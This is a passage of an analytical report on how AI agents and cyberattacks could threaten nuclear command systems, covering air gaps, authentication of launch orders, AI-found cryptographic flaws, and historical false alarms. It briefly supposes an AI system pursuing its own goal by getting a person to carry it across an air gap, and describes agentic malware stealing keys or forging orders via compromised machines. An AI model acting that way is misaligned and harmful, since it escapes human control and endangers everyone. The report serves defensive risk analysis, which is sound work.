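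The ability to reason doesn't give malware a new way across an air gap. But an agent might never send anything out, so checking what enters an isolated network matters more than watching for data that leaves it.

### How isolated are nuclear command systems?

In a chapter of *Project on Nuclear Issues* (Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2017), Jared Dunnmon concludes that air gaps, superior technology and human control don't always keep American NC3 safe, contrary to the usual assumption. The documented weaknesses he lists in the land-based missile force include possible entry into a "firewalled" part of NC3, which must be connected to something else if it needs a firewall.

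Some of the equipment is so old that it contains little to attack. GAO reported in 2016 that one system for coordinating the nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force replaced only in 2019. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, told GAO that because current weapons are old, they generally contain little information technology that is at risk, according to HSToday. Writing even ordinary malware for such old equipment would require understanding a machine that few living engineers have used.

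But some old military equipment runs common software. Dunnmon wrote in 2017 that British missile submarines used systems based on Windows XP, a consumer operating system from 2001. All the malware in ESET's survey attacked Windows.

Old systems are not necessarily isolated either. Unal and Lewis write that an Obama administration report found a potential weakness in the silos of Minuteman, the American land-based missile. According to their account, the silos' connection to the internet could have made the missiles' guidance malfunction. They cite a 2017 newspaper article by Blair, not the report itself. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a serious researcher, but the claim is second-hand, and the Air Force has had years to fix the problem if it existed.

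There may be no agreed list of the systems that need isolating. In 2017, GAO counted 62 component systems in the Air Force's share of NC3, which it put at 70 percent of the Department of Defense's total, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command*. That implies about 89 systems in all. More recent figures are over 100 for the Air Force and about 250 altogether. The network probably didn't almost triple in eight years, so people must be counting differently. Inspectors need to settle what counts as a system before they can confirm that every one is properly separated.

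Shanahan is more concerned about systems that no one has listed. He describes a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks, sensors and platforms that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. An intruder could corrupt a conventional sensor, and staff or an approved link would then carry its false readings into the nuclear system without any malware having to cross the air gap.

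Satellites can't have an air gap, since they exist to communicate. Dunnmon cites a 2014 study that found built-in passwords and backdoors in commercial satellite equipment that NATO forces also used. The hardened military satellites that carry nuclear orders are presumably much better protected. But the Pentagon is moving toward what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls hybrid space architectures, which generally combine military and commercial satellites. That could bring equipment like that in the 2014 study closer to nuclear communications.

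The military is also merging its everyday networks. Harper (2026) reports in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* that the Pentagon's major joint commands are to move their common unclassified and secret computing to one shared network by the end of fiscal 2028. That network isn't NC3, but the people who plan for and maintain nuclear forces also use ordinary office computers, and files they write there may end up on a disk bound for an isolated machine. A single network should be easier to monitor than many separate ones, but an intruder who got into it could reach more people.

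American NC3 is therefore best seen as many systems with different degrees of isolation. Judging by what each system has to do, an intruder would find it easier to reach planning, maintenance and supply records than the equipment that fires a missile, but only people with access to the real diagrams could confirm this. Much less is known about other countries. Unal and Lewis write that Russia was thought to use only domestic computer hardware until it began importing some, and it isn't clear how far its nuclear forces depend on the imports.

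### Does modernization help or hurt?

GAO says the United States is modernizing virtually all its nuclear capabilities, most of which date from the Cold War. Gebara (2026), testifying for the Air Force before the House of Representatives, described renewing everything from the missiles and aircraft to the command and communications systems.

During modernization, old and new equipment will have to work together for a decade or more, through adapters and temporary links that neither generation's designers planned for. Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the successor to Minuteman III should arrive in the early 2030s. The program's costs rose so far that the Pentagon withdrew its approval to proceed, and in February 2026 officials expected a new decision by the end of the year. GAO found critical risks in the transition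 between the two missiles (*National Security Snapshot*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy is extending the life of its E-6B relay aircraft to fiscal 2038 and asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026 to modernize that mission.

Critics of digital equipment argue that more software means more mistakes. Dunnmon uses a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code. A standard version of Linux had 15 million lines in 2011, so it would have contained about 15,000 errors. Most errors are harmless, but an attacker needs only a few that can be exploited. Hays adds that digital systems bring supply-chain problems that the old analog ones either did not have or had in a different form. HSToday reports that warheads due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more information technology, and that their designers are still considering how to manage the risk.

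On the other side, old equipment is safe mainly because it is obscure, and its owners have few ways to tell whether that protection has failed. It typically keeps few records of its activity and can't run modern monitoring software. Spare parts are scarce, so buyers may have to use suppliers they know less well. New equipment can check its software for tampering, raise an alarm when a machine behaves oddly, and be patched within days of a flaw's discovery. Hays also expects gains in speed and resilience. AI strengthens the case for new equipment, because a defender with the source code can use the same models as an attacker to find the flaws first.

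For systems that already have connections, such as warning and satellite communications, the case for modernization seems stronger than the case against it. These systems can't go back to isolation, so their owners may as well be able to monitor and repair them. The case is weaker for equipment that works alone and does one job, because a network connection gives malware another way in and may add only convenience.

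The result then depends on how well the Pentagon carries out the work, and there is little public evidence about that. Hays writes that too many organizations still share responsibility for NC3, even though the head of STRATCOM formally leads the whole enterprise. This is a particular danger for air gaps, because there may be no one responsible for the point where data passes from one organization's system to another's. Congressional Research Service analysts report that some members of Congress doubt that the Pentagon can prioritize NC3 modernization. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how effectively the department is reducing cyber risks to its "high-risk" NC3 systems. Its *Project Announcement* (2026) states only the audit's purpose, and the findings may well be classified.

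### Which attackers does an air gap stop?

A real air gap stops attacks that rely on a commercial AI model, because malware inside the network can't reach the developer's servers. The 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Claude would have failed at once inside an isolated network. For now, the models that attacked most effectively in AISI's tests can't be used inside such networks unless someone steals their files.

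An air gap should also stop almost all criminals, who have little reason to spend the time and money needed to cross it, though one of their worms could still get in by accident on someone's removable drive. A terrorist group would need the same time and money, and probably an insider.

An AI system pursuing a goal of its own would have to get a person to carry it across the air gap, knowingly or not, and then find enough computing power to run on the other side. This is possible in principle, but it would require more luck than any of the incidents so far did.

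An air gap only delays a capable state. States have crossed air gaps since at least the 2000s, and they can compromise a supplier or recruit a technician and then wait for years. AI agents will probably speed up the work on connected networks, such as choosing a supplier and studying stolen documents, but they can't make a technician carry a drive any sooner. The delay gives defenders time to find the malware if they inspect what comes in and know which machines they have.

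## Can authentication stop a forged launch order?

Even malware that has crossed an air gap can't launch anything just by sending a message that looks like an order, because crews and equipment check where an order came from. An attacker without the secret behind that check has almost no chance of passing it by guessing. The attacker would have to steal the secret, find a flaw in the mathematics, or take over a machine that creates or checks the orders. Agentic malware could help with the theft or the takeover.

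### How a receiver checks an order

Authentication verifies that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it. The formats nuclear forces use are secret, but the general method is common in ordinary computing.

Suppose a headquarters and a distant base share a secret key, which is a long random number. The headquarters wants to send the message "Exercise ends at noon". Its computer runs the message and the key through a fixed calculation to produce a short string of digits called a tag, then sends the message and the tag together. The base repeats the calculation on the message it received, using its own copy of the key, and compares the result with the tag. If someone changed "noon" to "nine" along the way, the tags won't match and the base rejects the message.

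An eavesdropper could still record a genuine message and resend it a month later with a valid tag. To prevent this, the sender puts a serial number or a time into the message before computing the tag, and the receiver rejects any message that is too old or that it has already seen. The eavesdropper can't update the number or time, because the tag would no longer match the message.

If headquarters and a base share a key, anyone who steals the base's copy can forge messages from headquarters. Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and receivers check the signature with a public key that can't produce new ones, so a thief who breaks into the base finds nothing that helps with forgery. However, most signatures depend on mathematical problems with a lot of internal structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

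### Why guessing doesn't work

A tag of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a 64-bit tag, that is about one chance in 18 quintillion. An attacker making a million guesses a second would need about 585,000 years to try every tag, and on average would succeed in half that time.

Even that example overstates the attacker's speed, because only the receiver can check whether a guessed tag is right. A thousand copies of a worm would not search a thousand times faster if they all had to send their guesses to the same receiver. If the receiver checked one message a second, the search would take 585 billion years, and someone would probably notice the rejected messages.

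An attacker who has recorded a genuine message and its tag can test guesses at the key on private computers without alerting anyone, which isn't possible with guesses at a tag. Keys therefore need to be longer than tags. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years.

A short code can also be strong if the device limits the number of attempts. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, which a computer could run through in a second. If the device locks after five wrong tries, the attacker's chance of guessing it is one in 200,000. But the always/never requirement applies here too, because an attacker who can't guess the code could enter five wrong ones on purpose and lock out the rightful owner.

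Better reasoning doesn't improve these odds. A good tag looks random to anyone without the key, so even the most capable AI model can do no better than guess at random.

### Getting around the mathematics

An agent trying to forge a launch order would do better to look for the authentication key. Agents have already collected passwords on real company networks, and a key left in an ordinary file is no harder to copy than a password. Well-designed systems keep keys in separate hardware that uses them but never reveals them.

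Malware may be able to forge an order without seeing the key. If it controls the computer that prepares messages, it can send a false message to the signing hardware and get back a valid tag. If it controls the computer that checks messages, it can display a forgery as genuine. Both attacks deceive the person relying on the result without breaking the cryptography. A manual check against a code on paper would catch the second attack.

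An attacker could also exploit programming mistakes to forge an order. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programmers use to encrypt data. The errors were in the code, and the algorithms themselves were sound. Nobody has said publicly whether any nuclear command system uses those libraries.

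### What AI and quantum computers have changed

AI could threaten the mathematics of cryptography as well as the software around it. Until 2026, it was reasonable to assume that only the software was at risk.

In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years, and the model found the flaw in about 60 hours of largely independent work (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (SC Media, 2026) reports that breaking the smallest test version took three hours and 42 minutes on a single large server. The flaw removes at least 20 of a larger version's intended 128 bits of security, which makes an attack about a million times easier but still impractical. HAWK was only a candidate for a US government standard,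 and Birch reports that its designers have since withdrawn it.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one, but it works only on a weakened version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It also requires an impractical amount of data.

AI has also found mistakes in how cryptographers combine sound parts. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents propose and test attacks, which a human then reviewed. The work found that eight published designs failed to meet their stated claims. In one, two different readable messages produced the same digest, the short summary that a signature scheme signs. A signature on one message would therefore also be valid for the other, which authentication is supposed to prevent.

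Quantum computers are a separate threat. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large one could break the most widely used digital signatures. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) notes that machines of that size are still in the future. They would help an attacker much less against shared keys. The best general method known would reduce a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach.

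Several of the planned replacements for today's signatures, known as post-quantum cryptography, depend on mathematical objects called lattices. On November 30, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some lattice problems. An independent panel estimated in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest current standards. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether they can make it practical.

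The more worrying news came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have not named the algorithms, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The new post-quantum standards are unaffected, which suggests that the flaws are in the older methods they replace. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

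The National Security Agency (NSA) had already reacted on December 2 by urging operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Under American law, national security systems include those used to command military forces, so the NSA's advice presumably covers NC3. The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. This mainly threatens secrecy, because someone who breaks a signature scheme in 2030 can read old messages if the same mathematics protected them, but can't go back and forge an order in 2026.

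It isn't publicly known whether launch orders depend on any of the affected algorithms. They may depend on them less than the internet does, because websites need public keys to communicate securely with strangers, whereas a military can deliver shared keys to its crews in person. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that AI is unlikely to break established shared-key methods. These methods are designed to scramble data without leaving a neat structure to exploit, and researchers have spent thousands of hours attacking them with little success. But the paper was written in July, before the autumn's run of AI proofs in mathematics and the December disclosures, and may prove overconfident.

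Some codes use no algorithm that an AI could break. The sender reads out a random string, and the recipient checks it against the same string on a sealed card. An attacker has to guess the string or steal it. On its own, a match shows only that the sender has a copy of the string, not that the rest of the message is unaltered.

### People, keys and locks

The best public description of the other barriers is Wiese's account of the Minuteman III missile in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article. Wiese explains that the NSA and STRATCOM supply the codes for enabling and launching the missiles. Enabling a missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol, is a separate step from launching it. Two people in an underground control center must then act together to send a "launch vote". The missile needs votes from two separate crews, so malware that deceived only one crew would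 not be enough to launch it.

This arrangement also protects the "always", because other crews can override a crew that tries to block a properly authorized launch. The Air Force screens personnel for both risks, looking for people who might launch without orders and people who might refuse to launch when ordered.

Officers told Wiese that the missile complex is "off the grid" in most situations and too old for most modern computers to reach. The Air Force has an interest in sounding reassuring, and Blair's account of the silos' internet connections contradicts part of this. Wiese also reports that the missiles can be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft if the underground crews can't act. A missile in that mode isn't fully isolated, so its safety depends heavily on authentication.

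Physical codes make remote theft harder because software can't open a locked container. Changing the Minuteman codes requires teams to visit the launch sites, where the work can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. But people can be careless with the containers. The magazine also reported that a missile crew at Minot, an air base in North Dakota, fell asleep while it was supposed to be watching a container of codes. The Air Force investigated and concluded that nobody had compromised the material.

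The final check is the permissive action link, a lock on the weapon itself that the crew cannot open until someone higher up releases the code. Such locks protect mainly against theft and disobedient crews. They protect less well against an impostor who has obtained the code, because they check the code but cannot check who entered it or why.

Other states use different safeguards. British submarine crews have no such locks, so they must recognize a forged order without a device to back them up. In Russia, according to Ryabikhin, a forger would need two officials' codes, and in peacetime even a perfect forgery would have no effect until the leadership had sent the "preliminary command" that Podvig describes. That requirement seems to protect better against a sudden forgery than anything in the published American procedure, but the protection would end once leaders sent the command in a crisis.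 The public evidence on China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea is too thin for a similar comparison. For *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Futter (2016) interviewed experts who worried that some nuclear-armed states use foreign hardware and software in their command systems. Such a state might be relying on a supplier's honesty as well as on its own codes.

### Eight zeros

Launch locks help only if the people who run them want them to work. President Kennedy ordered stronger controls in 1962, but Blair, a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, alleged that the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 from 1962 to 1977 and that every crew knew it. By his account, the Air Force installed the locks but left them effectively open because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorized launch.

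When members of Congress asked, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing documents. A 1973 technical manual gives zeros as the panel's normal setting, and the launch checklist from that period has no step for entering a secret code. An official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 program to remove the enabling code from the control centers, after which crews would receive it only with a launch order.

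The documents support Blair on the main point. If the Air Force had to remove the code from the control centers in 1977, crews already had it before then, and the lock did not restrain them. The denial could perhaps be defended narrowly, for example if the Air Force regarded the zeros as a resting position and not as a code, but that would hardly make the old arrangement safer.

The Air Force made the change because it wanted to reduce the number of crews and let one person sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, so it needed a technical lock to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule. With one person asleep, the other was effectively unsupervised, and an outside observer could not have learned this from the regulations.

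### The Navy's transmitter

*Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times essay by Blair reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a weakness that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s. Outside hackers could have gained control of a radio transmitter in Maine that the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy was so alarmed that it changed its procedures, and submarine crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source.

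Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, whom he did not name. No public document confirms it, and nothing suggests that anyone exploited the weakness. Control of a transmitter would not have given a hacker the codes, and the crews would still have checked any message he broadcast. If Blair's account is right, the Navy was not willing to rely on that check alone.

### When two checks are really one

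A second check on a launch order helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two checks wrongly accepts a forged order with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both accept it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if a shared flaw causes every failure, both checks fail together, so the probability stays at 0.01 and the second check adds no protection.

In real systems, the two checks are usually only partly independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a shared flaw defeats both checks, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0011, eleven times as high as with full independence. The shared flaw accounts for most of that probability, so improving either check separately would barely reduce it.

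Two checks can share parts in ways that are easy to overlook. Two radio channels may pass through the same computer on shore. Two crews in separate bunkers may run the same software and hold codes from the same office. Two officers side by side are a good defense against one of them going mad, but if a forged order looks perfect on the screen, both will probably believe it, as they were trained to do.

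These probabilities also describe random failures, but an intruder deliberately looks for a flaw that the checks share. An agent that can study how systems connect may be well suited to that search, though no public test has measured this on a network with independent authentication checks.

The defense is to build the checks differently from one another. Lindsay recommends varied systems for this reason, but notes that they are harder to fit together and that redundancy is expensive and gives staff more to process. The Cryptography Incident Review Group similarly encourages designers to combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations, so that a discovery about lattices, for example, would not defeat all of them. The old patchwork of American command systems may have some of this protection by accident, and modernization could remove it by giving every system the same software.

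### What a genuine order doesn't prove

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes three kinds of safeguards that nuclear states have developed. Torges works with Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, and wants militaries to adopt similar safeguards for autonomous weapons. "Integrity of command" means that the force acts only on genuine orders, and it includes authentication and protection of the machines that carry the orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force one compromised part can reach. For instance, a state might use different codes for different weapons so that a thief who stole one code could not unlock them all. "Soundness of command" checks the order itself, by requiring more than one person to agree to it or by letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

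Leaders have good reason to fund integrity and containment, since both protect their own control. They tend to resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and it usually needs their consent. In the United States, for example, the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. One of the officers in Wiese's article says there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system", which may well be true of the missile and its crews, but it does not cover the president's decision. Blair told Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, that he had briefed some 30 members of Congress on how to revise the launch procedure.

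Torges also points out that human subordinates provide some soundness even when no rule requires it. They can question, delay or refuse an order that makes no sense. If a state replaced its launch crews with software that obeyed every valid code, it would lose that check, and authentication couldn't replace it because an authentication tag doesn't show whether an order is wise.

An intruder still has options that don't involve forgery. Futter separates attacks that "enable" a launch from those that "disable" nuclear forces. Authentication directly prevents only one attack on his list, a false launch order. It doesn't stop an attacker from blocking a true order, since a message that never arrives has no tag to check. It can show that a warning came from a particular radar station, but not that the radar detected a missile. In an interview published by NTI, an American nonprofit concerned with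 nuclear risks, one specialist thought it "very, very unlikely" that a hacker could launch or detonate a weapon, but listed misleading the people in charge as a possibility. If the president ordered a launch because of such an attack, the order would be genuine, and every check would correctly accept it.

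## What harm could an intruder do without launching a weapon?

An intruder in a nuclear command network could show leaders an attack that isn't happening, cut them off from their forces, sabotage war plans or missiles, or make them doubt that their weapons would work. None of this requires a forged launch order, which would have to pass authentication. Nobody has publicly documented a cyberattack that did any of these things to a nuclear command network. But faults and mistakes have caused false warnings and cut contact with missiles, and those accidents give some idea of how people might respond to an attack.

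*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes four scenarios that NTI examined with a group of former officials, military leaders and specialists: a false warning of an attack during a crisis, a cyberattack that cuts vital communications, malicious code that gets into weapons through the supply chain, and a cyberattack that helps thieves steal a weapon. The group considered all four plausible and worried that such attacks could also make a government lose confidence in its own nuclear force. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a forged launch order less credible.

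Stealing a nuclear bomb would take people at the base as well as malware. An intruder might disable electronic locks, cameras or alarms, but guards could still stop the thieves, and a permissive action link would make a stolen bomb hard to use. The worry is theft during a moment of disorder, such as the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, when Incirlik Air Base, which stores American nuclear bombs, lost its power supply and the Turkish authorities detained its commander.

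### False warnings

To fake an attack, an intruder would have to tamper with either the sensors or the systems that carry their reports. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention altering infrared sensors before the military receives them, and feeding false alerts into the computers that pass warnings on. The second method is probably easier, because the intruder has to imitate only a message, not the heat of a rocket engine. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a third party or a non-state group is the most plausible culprit. A state planning a real attack would be more likely to blind the warning system than to set it off.

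Warning staff are used to dismissing false signs of attack. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. They counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. There were another 69 in the first half of 1980, or one every two or three days. More senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference" four times between October 1979 and June 1980. A further stage, which would have brought in the president, had never been needed.

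One of those four alarms, on November 9, 1979, looked to operators like a full-scale Soviet attack meant to destroy American command centers, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The data came from a simulation. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

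Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger." NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), this should prevent test data from reaching the live system again.

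The 1979 alarm shows that a computer can present trained officers with a coherent, realistic false attack, and that the military may keep such attacks on its own computers for training. Separating these training attacks from the live system protects against intruders as well as accidents.

### The chip that wrote 2s

The alarm of June 3, 1980, was much less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post later received a warning of submarine-launched missiles. A flying command post in the Pacific took off.

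According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of those zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. The error recurred three days later, when they ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was still not quite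 complete.

An intruder in that equipment could have sent warnings of a more plausible attack than the chip did, and NORAD's staff would have been just as unaware of them. The fixes would have helped against either a chip failure or an intruder. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting bomber crews.

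Official accounts differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data correctly at every step. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both could be right if GAO meant steps such as sending bombers into the air and the senators meant an irreversible launch.

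A false warning may have come close to reaching the president. Former CIA director Robert Gates recounts in a memoir that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called back to say it involved 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The June date seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before three and involved a chip that wrote 2s, which could easily have produced the number 2,200.

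### One officer's doubts

In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives a common version of the story, in which only Petrov's doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. That probably overstates his role, because if Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is right, a satellite warning alone would not normally have led to a launch. Petrov did not endorse a false warning to his superiors at a tense time when they might have believed it.

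His judgment depended on the small number of missiles. An intruder who knew how officers reason could have shown him hundreds. A different type of sensor is better protection against this kind of error, because a radar would not mistake sunlight for a missile.

### Why accidents are imperfect evidence

In all these cases, people had clues that a deliberate attacker would try to remove. A chip fails at an arbitrary time and produces arbitrary numbers, but an attacker could choose plausible numbers and wait for a crisis to send them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, thinks officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. This was quite possible, since in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet training exercise included a missile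 whose path at first appeared to lead to the United States.

A deliberate false warning is also harder to produce than an accidental one. A fault in the right place can cause one without access, planning or knowledge, whereas an intruder would have to reach that place and then keep the false warning consistent across several displays, the sensor sites and the officers who phone each other. The recorded false alarms all ended harmlessly, which shows that staff can recognize a false warning, but there are too few cases to establish how often they would fail.

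Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An intruder might use false warnings to make staff slow to believe a true one. That would threaten the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and a check that rejects false alarms would do little to prevent it.

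### Two alarms through one computer

Confirming a satellite's warning by radar helps only to the extent that the two reports reach warning staff independently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is under way at 1 in every 100,000 moments. Each of two sensors detects a real attack 99 percent of the time and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 moments when there is no attack. Out of 100 million moments, an attack is under way in 1,000, and both sensors detect it in about 980 of those. If the sensors' errors are independent, both give a false alarm together in only about 100 of the remaining 99,999,000 moments. About 980 of the 1,080 double alarms are therefore real, so a double alarm means about a 91 percent chance of attack.

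If both sensors' reports pass through one compromised computer, it may make an alarm from one sensor look like an alarm from both. The second alarm then adds no information. As with one sensor, there are 990 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent. Operators would see the same two alarms whether or not the computer was compromised, so if they didn't know it was, they might put the chance at 91 percent.

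The general formula, for a prior chance p, a detection rate d, a false alarm rate f and n independent alarms, is

chance of attack = pdⁿ / (pdⁿ + (1 − p)fⁿ).

The compromised computer reduces n from 2 to 1 without anyone noticing.

The mistake is more dangerous in a crisis. If the prior chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000, two alarms through the compromised computer raise it to about 50 percent, but operators who assume the alarms are independent would believe it was 99.9 percent.

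Even the 1 percent figure assumes that false alarms are as rare as an ordinary sensor's, but an intruder can choose when to cause them. Suppose the sensors are independent again, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is faking both alarms at that moment, the same as the prior chance of an attack. The probability that the attack is real then falls from 91 percent to about 47 percent. Two alarms are therefore convincing only if staff have very good reason to think that nobody has tampered with the computers between them and the sensors.

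The American network of 1980 was partly protected against this. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD. The other radars, including those that would detect land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and passed on the results. A corrupted computer at NORAD could therefore have faked a radar's confirmation of an attack by land-based missiles, but the other command posts could still have checked the satellite data. It is not public whether today's network has the same weak point.

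### Interrupted communications

Cutting a link takes less skill than faking a warning, because the intruder only has to stop or delay messages. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider links between leaders and commanders, between operators and weapons, and between rival governments trying to calm a crisis. In their example, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of American missiles and can't reach anyone in the United States to ask about it.

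In October 2010, a hardware fault cut communication with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. These were roughly a ninth of US land-based missiles at the time. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that a cyberattack could have done the same. The incident is good evidence that one fault can affect an entire squadron at once, but weaker evidence that an intruder could cause such a fault, because the hardware that failed may not have been reachable from outside. The outage also happened in peacetime, when 45 minutes without contact did no harm.

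Malware can also block communications that no one meant it to attack. In 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and stopped a safety display for five hours. It did this by spreading so fast that it overloaded networks. The reactor was shut down at the time, so losing the display mattered less than it might have. A self-spreading agent that sent large amounts of traffic between its copies could also overload networks by accident.

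Staff would usually notice a dead line quickly. In 1980, NORAD sent constant test messages to check its lines, although a faulty chip corrupted some of them. Staff would find it harder to tell whether a breakdown or an attack had caused the failure, but if an order has to get through, having spare routes matters more than knowing the cause. A line check could also miss an intruder who interfered only with certain messages. A better test is an exercise that sends realistic orders all the way to the crews and confirms what they received.

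### Corrupted plans and weapons

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer list planning systems among the possible targets but don't describe an attack on one, so the details here are inference. An intruder might change a target's coordinates, the timing of a strike or the record of which missiles are fit for use. Unlike a false warning, such a change could have no effect until a war years later. Comparing the plan with a copy on a separate system would probably reveal the change, unless a routine update had already replaced the copy with the false version. Planners who know the material might also notice a target in the wrong place, but would be less likely to notice one that had moved by a kilometer.

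An intruder could corrupt the weapons themselves only by altering a component before it was installed or during maintenance. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer imagine someone who passes a contractor's background checks and adds malicious code to digital parts. Secure factories make many key components of American nuclear weapons, but the agency responsible for the warheads has warned that relying more on foreign suppliers may create risks.

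Inspection and testing are the main checks, and the Air Force regularly test-fires Minuteman missiles without nuclear warheads. But a few tests can miss a problem that affects only some missiles. If one missile in ten contained a bad part, four randomly chosen test flights would include at least one such missile only 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Even then, the test would not reveal code that stayed dormant during the flight. Inspectors therefore also need to examine the parts and their software.

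### Lost confidence in the force

An intruder may not have to alter anything to make a government doubt its weapons. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false but credible claim to have planted malware could have the same effect as real malware. A group that had broken into an unimportant office network could publish a few genuine documents and claim to have reached the missiles too.

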